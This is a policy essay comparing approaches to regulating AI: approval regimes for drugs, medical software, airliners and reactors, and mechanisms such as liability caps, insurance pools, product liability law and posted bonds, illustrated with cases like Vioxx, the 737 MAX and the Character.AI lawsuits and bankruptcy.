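When the US began requiring proof that drugs work, the FDA also reviewed older drugs. It eventually found that about a third of the new drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, when it checked mainly for safety, were ineffective. That was a high rate of false approval, and it mattered because a patient who takes a useless drug may miss a treatment that works.

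### What a drug trial can detect

A company first tests a drug on animals. It then runs phase I trials to check whether the drug is toxic in healthy volunteers, and phase II and III trials to check whether it is safe and works in patients. Phase III trials usually compare hundreds or thousands of patients who take the drug with others who take a placebo or an existing treatment. After approval, the regulator often asks for further trials and collects reports of side effects.

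*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why approval before use works for drugs. The product is a molecule that does not change after approval, and the regulator can find the companies that make it and watch their trials. The likely harms, such as liver damage, are fairly well known, and doctors can measure them. These conditions depend partly on institutions, such as the hospitals that run trials and the insurers that refuse to pay for unapproved drugs.

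Trials sometimes stop a harmful drug that looked promising. Pfizer expected torcetrapib to prevent heart attacks because it sharply raised "good" cholesterol. In a phase III trial of about 15,000 patients, 93 of those who took it died, compared with 59 in the other group, and Pfizer abandoned the drug in December 2006. If a million people had taken it, the same difference would have meant about 4,500 extra deaths in a year and a half. If companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked, Pfizer might have sold torcetrapib based on its effect on cholesterol.

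The usual standard for a single trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass, and trials are typically large enough to give an effective drug an 80% chance of passing. In the earlier example of a regulator who can hold back a new AI model for one period, an equally accurate test would catch 97.5% of dangerous models and wrongly block 20% of safe ones. Waiting would then be worth about 7.2, compared with 5 for immediate release. Drug trials are therefore accurate enough to justify a delay to check whether a drug does what its maker claims.

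Clinical trials are much worse at finding rare side effects. Suppose a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one such case, which doctors might blame on something else. A 69% chance, the lowest that justified waiting in the earlier example, would require giving the drug to almost 12,000 people. If two million people took the drug after it went on sale, it would destroy the livers of about 200 of them.

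Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, shows how long it can take to discover a more common danger. The FDA approved it in May 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with an older painkiller, but Merck argued that the older drug protected the heart. The FDA did not add a warning about this finding until April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004 because of a trial testing whether it prevented growths in the colon. In that trial, 46 of about 1,300 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 of about 1,300 on a placebo.

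About 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx by then. One FDA scientist estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, so liability still mattered after the regulator had approved the drug.

### How strict the test should be

The same standard of proof may not suit every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used data on how much death and disability each disease causes to estimate the harm to patients from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one. They then looked for the trial design that would minimise the total harm. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing one that works. For milder diseases, the side effects of a useless drug matter more.

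Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019, the published version) found that trials for pancreatic cancer should accept a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of approving a useless drug, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, the best figure was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard is too lenient. In the 2015 version, the best figures were 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

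Suppose companies test 200 drugs for a deadly disease and half of them work. Under the usual standard, about 80 effective drugs and two or three useless ones pass. If the FDA accepted a 25% chance of passing a useless drug in trials of the same size, about 98 effective drugs and 25 useless ones would pass. Patients with no other treatment would probably want the 18 extra effective drugs. But doctors would find it harder to tell which drugs worked, and companies would have less reason to run a better trial once their drug was on sale.

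The calculation counts only harm to patients in the trial or with the disease. A product that could also injure bystanders would need a stricter standard.

### The drugs that did not arrive

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) summarises his main result, that after the law companies introduced about 16 new drug compounds a year, compared with the 41 that earlier trends implied. The number also fell by 54% relative to Britain.

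Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year that they would have spent on ineffective drugs. He put the loss from having fewer new drugs and less information about them at $300–400 million, and the loss from weaker competition at about $50 million. The net loss was therefore $250–350 million a year, which he compared to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

The FDA replied that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly constant for 22 years, and that the missing drugs were therefore mostly minor. Peltzman objected that judging which drugs were important was a matter of opinion, and that an unpublished version of the agency's list showed a decline. The agency also pointed out that the fall in new drugs had begun before 1962, but Peltzman had taken that into account.

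His estimate that ineffective drugs had cost consumers so little is a weaker part of his argument. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors, sales of new drugs would have fallen within four years as the doctors learned the truth. Sales hardly fell, so he concluded there had been little waste. But Seidman observes that doctors learn little about a drug from experience unless they run large controlled experiments. If so, doctors could have kept prescribing useless drugs for years. The FDA's finding that a third of the older drugs did not work suggests that many doctors did.

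William Wardell, a professor of pharmacology, compared particular drugs instead of totals. He found that Britain had more new drugs than the United States between 1962 and 1971, and that British doctors considered many of the extra drugs important. The harm from side effects seemed small. He wanted to keep approval but allow more drugs on sale early and watch them closely afterwards.

At a Senate hearing in 1973, Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs that Britain had and the United States lacked, practolol and oxprenolol. Within about two years, British doctors had linked practolol to serious damage to the eyes and abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Oxprenolol remained on sale in Britain for decades. Practolol therefore supports the FDA's caution, while oxprenolol supports the agency's critics.

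The evidence of delay inside the agency was clearer. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had the power to block new ones. The FDA removed the bottleneck, and Wardell testified in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly.

Regulators have a personal reason to delay. Alexander Schmidt, FDA commissioner in the 1970s, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, but that hearings about approvals were too numerous to count. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) says people who die for lack of a good drug are buried in an "invisible graveyard". An AI agency would face the same bias whenever its refusal led to the deaths of people nobody could identify.

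### Faster reviews and their price

By 1992 the FDA had a large backlog of applications. Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. The FDA expected approval times to fall from 20 months to 12, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. In 2024 the median for novel drugs was 11.7 months, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*.

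Some of the remaining delay comes from applications that fail at first. The FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones filed in the 2024 financial year in the first round of review, according to preliminary figures in its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*. The rest include weak applications that it was right to reject and probably some for good drugs that patients will get later than necessary, but the figures do not separate the two.

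GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, attributes the faster reviews to the fees. A 2003 study by researchers at Michigan and Harvard, covered in Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), found that the fee programme had made no difference. Both could be right if extra reviewers shorten the wait regardless of how their salaries are funded.

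Deadlines may have made some decisions worse. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were almost seven times as high, and the odds of a new severe (black-box) warning were more than three times as high. Vioxx was one of the drugs the FDA approved at the deadline.

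Only a few of the 337 drugs were withdrawn, so the withdrawal figure is imprecise, and FDA officials disputed an earlier study by some of the same researchers. The result is still plausible, because reviewers settle the label and its warnings in the final weeks. If approvals cluster just before a deadline, regulators have reason to review those decisions again.

*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compares drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Of those approved before it, 21.2 per 100 later received a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 26.7 per 100 of those approved after it. These figures are the closest thing to a rate of false approval, but they overstate it because a drug with a new warning may still do far more good than harm. Better monitoring can also raise them.

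The benefits of speed may well outweigh these drawbacks. Mulligan cites a study by Philipson and others that found the 1992 reforms greatly benefited patients and drug companies with minimal loss of safety. In 2020 the FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after its makers applied, and Mulligan estimates that the net benefits of such quick decisions were unprecedented. The FDA saved time on its own work but still had evidence from a trial with over 40,000 people.

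### Medical software that changes

A pill's ingredients stay the same, but a company can update software every month. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI by July 2025, according to TechTarget. Most help doctors read medical images. A developer can test such a tool before release because it has one narrow job. For example, the developer of a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans can run it on 1,000 scans that specialists have already checked and count the mistakes.

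The FDA often asks for less evidence than full approval requires. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes full approval, which requires clinical studies but applies only to the riskiest devices. Nearly all AI devices instead go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and does not have to run a new trial on patients. The older device may itself have reached the market because it resembled a still older one, so small differences can add up.

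A maker normally needs another clearance for an update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress created an alternative in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI two years later. The maker can submit a change plan with its application, describing which parts of the software it expects to change, how it will test each new version and what result the version must achieve. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without asking again.

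Suppose the tool for brain scans finds 92% of bleeds. Its plan might let the maker release a version retrained for a new brand of scanner only if that version still finds at least 90% of bleeds on a fixed set of test scans and raises false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy ones. If the maker wants the tool to detect tumours as well, it needs a new clearance, because that is a different use. The regulator can approve a range of future versions in advance only because it knows what to measure.

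Companies do not always have to submit medical software for review. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a program from the hospital software company Epic, without FDA clearance, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the program in 2021, it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed much worse than the company had said. A review that required a test at an independent hospital would probably have caught this.

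Clearance does not prevent every problem either. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared in this way.

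The 43% is a share of recalls, many of which concern the same few devices. Only 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year. The 43% may also be too high because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 had little time by November 2024 to be recalled after its first year. Healthcare Brew (2025) quotes a spokesperson for the US health department as saying the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

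Lack of testing seems to matter more than the timing. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) also found, in a sample of 903 devices, more recalls among those with missing information on clinical studies. Neither study proves that more testing would have prevented the recalls, since careful companies may both test more and make better products.

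Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Alternatively, their devices may have more users, who notice more faults. Recalls cover only problems that someone found and acted on, so they miss a tool that gives wrong answers in a hospital where nobody checks. Lee and colleagues propose requiring trials on new patients or issuing clearances that expire unless the maker confirms that the device works.

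### Airliners and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of each type of airliner, the factory's production system and every individual aircraft. A failure that could cause a crash must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, two independent sensors will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion. The calculation holds only if the parts fail independently and the engineers have thought of every way the aircraft could fail.

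Physical tests find some faults before an aircraft carries passengers. In 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 broke in a ground test just short of the load it had to bear, one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and Airbus strengthened it. Flying has also become much safer. Between 2018 and 2022, one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. Better pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigations contributed to this improvement along with certification.

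The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than the regulator does, but they work for a company that wants the certificate soon.

Boeing was in a hurry to develop the 737 MAX because Airbus was selling a rival aircraft that used less fuel. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail about four times as far as first planned, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for safety never learned of the change. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and react within seconds,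 although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia set off MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down, and the crash killed 189 people. The FAA sent airlines a warning about how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346.

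The FAA had therefore made one mistake before approval and another after it. The later one is harder to excuse, because monitoring had revealed within days of the first crash that the software was dangerous. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, two days after China did. A regulator that discovers a danger also has to be willing to stop the product.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, act only once for each event and never overpower the pilots. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS to the FAA, gave the agency more control over the employees who act for it, and set civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of the disclosure duty. The FAA also took back the job of issuing the final certificate for each 737 MAX, then began sharing it with Boeing again in September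 2025.

Stricter checks take time. Boeing planned to deliver its next large aircraft, the 777X, in 2020, but in October 2025 it moved the date to 2027. Engine problems and the pandemic caused some of the delay. While they wait, airlines keep flying older aircraft, which burn more fuel but are very safe. Wrongly refusing to approve an aircraft therefore leads to far fewer deaths than wrongly keeping an effective drug from dying patients.

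Monitoring worked well for another Boeing aircraft, the 787. Boeing had calculated that the plane's batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened twice within two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, so the real rate seemed to be at least 200 times the predicted one. The FAA grounded the fleet after the second incident, and nobody died. Boeing's calculation before approval was badly wrong, but it gave the regulator a number to compare with experience.

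### Reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both the plant and the people who run it. A company must show that its design can withstand accidents, earthquakes and floods at a particular site. Control operators must pass written and simulator exams and renew their licences every six years. At least two NRC inspectors normally work at each plant throughout its life.

A reactor suits this kind of review because it stays in one place, has one purpose and releases radiation that instruments can measure. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and about half of the fuel melted. A thick containment building, which the licence required, kept in nearly all of the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no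 such building when it exploded in 1986. The reactors differed in other ways, but the comparison is good evidence that a requirement set in advance prevented a disaster.

The NRC had missed a warning, though. The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had made a similar mistake before they corrected it, but nobody made sure that other plants learned from this. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of steel to contain the pressure. The NRC had inspectors on site and had wanted the plant to shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but it gave way to the company, which wanted to keep the plant running, and let it operate until February 2002.

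No radiation accident at an American commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public, and Seidman's question about drugs, whether protection has become overprotection, applies even more strongly to reactors. Coal plants in Europe in the 2000s caused roughly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so delaying one by a year would cause about 200 deaths if coal replaced its output, or about 20 if natural gas did. Winter and Bullock's claim that barriers to nuclear power have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths uses this kind of comparison.

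It is less clear how much of the delay comes from licensing. The company behind the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The reactors started selling power in 2023 and 2024, and the project cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Construction took almost three times as long as licensing. Changes that needed the NRC's permission took up some of that time, but faulty parts, an unfinished design and the main contractor's bankruptcy took up much of it.

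Licensing is a heavier burden for small companies with new designs. NuScale applied at the end of 2016 for approval of a small reactor, submitted about two million pages of supporting documents and spent more than $500 million on the process. The NRC finished the certification in January 2023. That November, NuScale and its first customers cancelled the project because its expected cost had risen too much. Missing evidence also counts against the applicant. In 2022 the NRC refused an application from another start-up, Oklo, because the company had not provided enough information about possible accidents, though Oklo was free to apply again.

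A law of July 2024 required the NRC to work more efficiently and to charge developers of advanced reactors lower fees. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to write rules that would require a decision within 18 months on any new reactor and within 12 months on keeping an existing one open. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of a reactor planned by TerraPower, about 18 months after accepting the application, rather than the 27 months they had originally expected.

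The FDA's experience is a reason to watch which reactors are approved in the last weeks before the deadline, but accidents are too rare to show whether the faster reviews are worse. If hurried reviews doubled each reactor's yearly risk of a meltdown from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000, ten new reactors would have, on average, one meltdown every 500 years rather than every 1,000. Inspectors would have to look for smaller failures instead, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that sticks open.

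## Can liability deter a harm too large to pay for?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to prevent reactor accidents, but American law also decides in advance who pays if one happens. Companies would not build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped their liability and required them to arrange money for victims before any accident. The act is a long-running attempt to make private firms cover a harm larger than most of them could pay for alone.

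### The nuclear pool

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for nuclear accidents. The owners of each plant must buy as much liability insurance as the market offers, currently $500 million per site. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge. The two layers provide about $16.3 billion per accident. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest. After a severe release of radiation, owners lose most of their legal defences, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

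The largest bill so far came from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers had $140 million available, and people could already make claims when Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Adjusters advanced money for living expenses and also covered lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. No accident has used the shared layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. Owners would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the full amount would take almost seven years to arrive.

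The scheme is better at compensating victims than at making owners careful. If a company with one reactor causes a $16 billion accident, its insurers pay the first $500 million and the company pays at most $166 million, the same as the owner of any other reactor. The damage to its own plant would cost it far more. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, and the company lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. An AI developer whose model attacks other people's computers does not have this incentive to be careful, because its own data centre is not damaged.

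Sharing the bill for an accident gives nuclear plant owners a reason to watch each other. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. They also feared stricter regulation and losing public support, so the shared bill was probably only part of the reason.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. Supporters reply that victims get a reliable source of money, which an ordinary lawsuit might not provide. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. Suppose an accident at one reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion above the cap. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 a year, the cap is worth about $740,000 a year to the owner, or 9 cents for each megawatt-hour a large reactor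 produces. If the chance is one in 10,000, the cap is worth 92 cents a megawatt-hour. Wholesale electricity often costs around $50 a megawatt-hour, so the subsidy would be 0.2% to 2% of the price.

Removing the cap would not necessarily produce more money. Japanese law sets no limit on a reactor operator's liability, but the 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $90 billion in damage, and the government had to rescue the operator.

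A pool for AI similar to the American nuclear pool would cover a smaller share of the worst harms. If five frontier developers each pledged $10 billion, the $50 billion total would cover 1% of a $5 trillion catastrophe. The nuclear pool would cover about 18% of a $90 billion accident at one reactor.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

The AI harms now before the courts are much smaller. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families later sued too. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Early in 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Because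 of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, filed the first suit against OpenAI over a death. By December 2026 there were 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in California, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), the organisation behind it, accuses OpenAI of negligence. In another, the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

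Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly accusing it of calling its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, and the complaints cite the break-in at Hugging Face. A state can therefore sue a developer under general law over an incident that injured nobody, although it is not yet clear that it will win. As of 1 December, families suing OpenAI over deaths were still finding out whether the law could hold the company responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

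These plaintiffs have better evidence than Shavell's lung cancer patient, who could not tell what had caused the illness. A chatbot company may hold a record of every message. Habib's father could count 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions. The transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, but a jury still has to decide how much those messages contributed to a suicide that may have had several causes.

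Lawsuits may already have made one company more careful. Character.AI added pop-ups directing users to mental health services, and in late 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Senators were also investigating the company that year, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure. A year is short compared with an antitrust case, but children kept using the old version during that time.

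### Collecting from Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, but when it filed it had between $50 million and $100 million in assets and more than $50 million in debt (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*).

The lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Second-hand figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) suggest that the main problem was the cost of computing. The company spent $10 million a month on it in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, so it would have lost money even if nobody had sued.

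A bankruptcy filing pauses lawsuits against the company and puts people with claims in a queue with its other creditors. Character Technologies had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed and had been losing $8–9 million a month (Rijo (2026), *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*). At that rate, it would have roughly $37 million left at the end of December. Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The cash part of the platform bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026).

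These sums add up to about $80 million before lawyers' fees. Suppose the company owes $50 million to ordinary creditors and people with injury claims win another $150 million, a figure invented for this example. If all these claims rank equally, each claimant would get 40 cents on the dollar. The families who settled earlier were in a better position. Insurers reimbursed the company for certain settlements, according to the court papers.

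The buyer does not intend to take over the old claims. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company is selling its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the contract also required the court to find that the buyer was not liable for users' interactions with the service before the sale. The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December. If it approves these terms, the chatbot will continue under a new owner, and anyone it injured before the sale can claim only against the old company's remaining assets.

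Some victims may not hear about the bankruptcy in time. The company says its 163 million users are not creditors, and it planned to inform them through blog posts and links in the app (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). A parent who has not yet connected a child's illness with the chatbot is unlikely to read the company's blog.

Victims can also struggle to recover damages because much of an AI company's value lies in its staff, who can leave before a court rules. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire back its founders, and much of that money went to shareholders. By October 2026, 66 of the 86 remaining employees had accepted jobs at Disney. The families had also sued Google, which joined the settlements. Without a wealthy second defendant, they might have recovered much less.

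OpenAI, by contrast, could afford to lose all 33 coordinated cases. At $10 million each, it would owe $330 million, and it is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The bankruptcy is therefore evidence about small developers, and a quite ordinary harm may be enough to ruin one.

### The law in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and counts software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that American courts have not settled. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The maker also remains responsible for its own updates and can be liable for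 what a system learns after the sale.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work, but not purely financial losses. Only people can claim, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used it. A maker can escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did.

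The old law let countries cap a company's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products, at no less than €70 million. The new law removes that option but does not require companies to buy insurance. Governments may set up funds for victims when the manufacturer is insolvent, but they do not have to. A European company like Character.AI could therefore run out of money in the same way.

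The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 for cases in which the victim has to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Claims based on carelessness therefore still fall under 27 different national laws.

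### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that will have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can charge a careless firm more, leave the firm to pay the first part of any loss, inspect it, or refuse to cover it until it takes a precaution. But insurance can also make firms less careful because somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers' efforts outweigh moral hazard, so that firms take better care than they would under liability alone. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

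Insurers have sometimes policed their customers' risks and sometimes been slow to do so. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to check its customers' boilers at a time when explosions were common. An inspector could see a cracked plate, and the insurer stood to lose money if the inspector missed it. In the 2010s, cyber insurers competed for customers with low prices and short questionnaires, and many began to demand basic protections only after ransomware attacks had cost them heavily.

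Trout expects insurers to do the most good when the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who aren't the developer's customers. Customers of an unreliable chatbot can leave, so its developer already has a commercial reason to fix it. A hospital attacked by someone else's AI agent can't put that pressure on the developer. Managers also tend to underestimate disasters they have never seen, but an insurer has to consider them to set a price. Trout adds that insurance works best if the law makes one party liable regardless of fault, because the insurer then knows what it is covering.

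The amount of cover matters as much as the insurer's skill. In the earlier example of a judgment-proof developer with $50 billion, precautions costing $200 million a year would halve the 0.1% yearly risk of a $500 billion accident. If the law required insurance for the whole $500 billion, and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the precautions would cut the premium from $500 million to $250 million a year, so the developer would buy them. With a $20 billion policy, they would cut the premium by only $10 million a year. They would also reduce the developer's expected loss of its own assets by $25 million a year, but the total saving of $35 million is far below $200 million. A $20 billion policy would itself be 40 times the largest that the market offers for a nuclear site.

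An insurer could instead make the precautions a condition of cover. But a rival could win the customer by not requiring them, and would expect to pay only $10 million a year more in claims. Trout therefore wants the law to steer the largest developers towards a single specialised insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. The law would also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the firm they insure, because they leave the risk with that firm. Trout considers a broad requirement for shallow cover a worse option, since developers could satisfy it with a cheap policy for routine harms.

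A mutual insurer would make developers pay for each other's accidents, as reactor owners would. If five developers with $50 billion each pledged everything they had, they would together lose $250 billion in the $500 billion accident. The precautions would then cut the group's expected losses by $125 million a year, five times the saving for one uninsured developer but still less than the $200 million they cost. Pooling would get the industry to take the precautions if they cost $100 million.

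Insurers can also refuse to cover a risk. All American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because Price-Anderson covers them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A firm might take an exclusion as a warning that its product is dangerous, but the exclusion also leaves it with no insurer to inspect it. Unless the law requires cover, exclusions are likely to be most common for the risks that most need inspection.

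### Money posted in advance

Another way to make sure a developer can pay is to collect the money before it deploys a model. The developer would deposit a bond with an independent holder. It would get the money back if it followed the rules and lose it if it did something unsafe, such as deploying the model without a safety certificate, even if no harm followed. Under Weil's punitive damages, by contrast, a court can charge for the larger risk only after a small accident.

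The bond can be smaller than the catastrophe because it only has to make the unsafe act unprofitable. If a developer gains *G* by skipping a safety check, and inspectors catch it with probability *q*, the bond must be larger than *G* ÷ *q*. Suppose skipping the final tests would get a model to market three months early and earn an extra $2 billion. The bond must exceed $2.5 billion if inspectors catch 80% of such breaches, and $10 billion if they catch only 20%. The formula does not include the size of the possible accident, so a $5 trillion catastrophe needs no larger bond than a $5 billion one if the gain and the chance of detection are the same.

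A bond may also slow a race between developers. In the example based on Tan's race model, deploying first was worth −5 and coming second −10. If the first player loses a bond of 6 for deploying without a certificate, deploying first is worth −11, so waiting is better whatever the other player does. A payment due only after a catastrophe would have to be more than 50 to have the same effect, because the catastrophe happens one time in ten. Tan sets the liability higher, at the combined loss of both players, which is 200 in this example. A bond also does not depend on a court surviving the catastrophe.

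But the formula also shows when a bond would fail. If the first company to build artificial general intelligence expected to gain $1 trillion, and inspectors caught 80% of breaches, the bond would have to exceed $1.25 trillion, which no developer could post. Tan's other remedy, sharing the prize, would reduce the bond needed. If the winner had to give the other player 48% of the $1 trillion and kept 52%, going first would be worth only $40 billion more than coming second. A bond of just over $50 billion would then be enough, which is about everything the developer in the earlier examples owns.

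Bonds cost developers money even if no developer ever loses one. If a developer pays 8% a year to raise money and earns 4% on the deposit, a $2.5 billion bond costs it $100 million a year. A start-up with $500 million could not post it. A regulator could set smaller bonds for smaller firms, since they usually have less to gain from a breach, but not for a start-up whose next model might overtake everyone else's.

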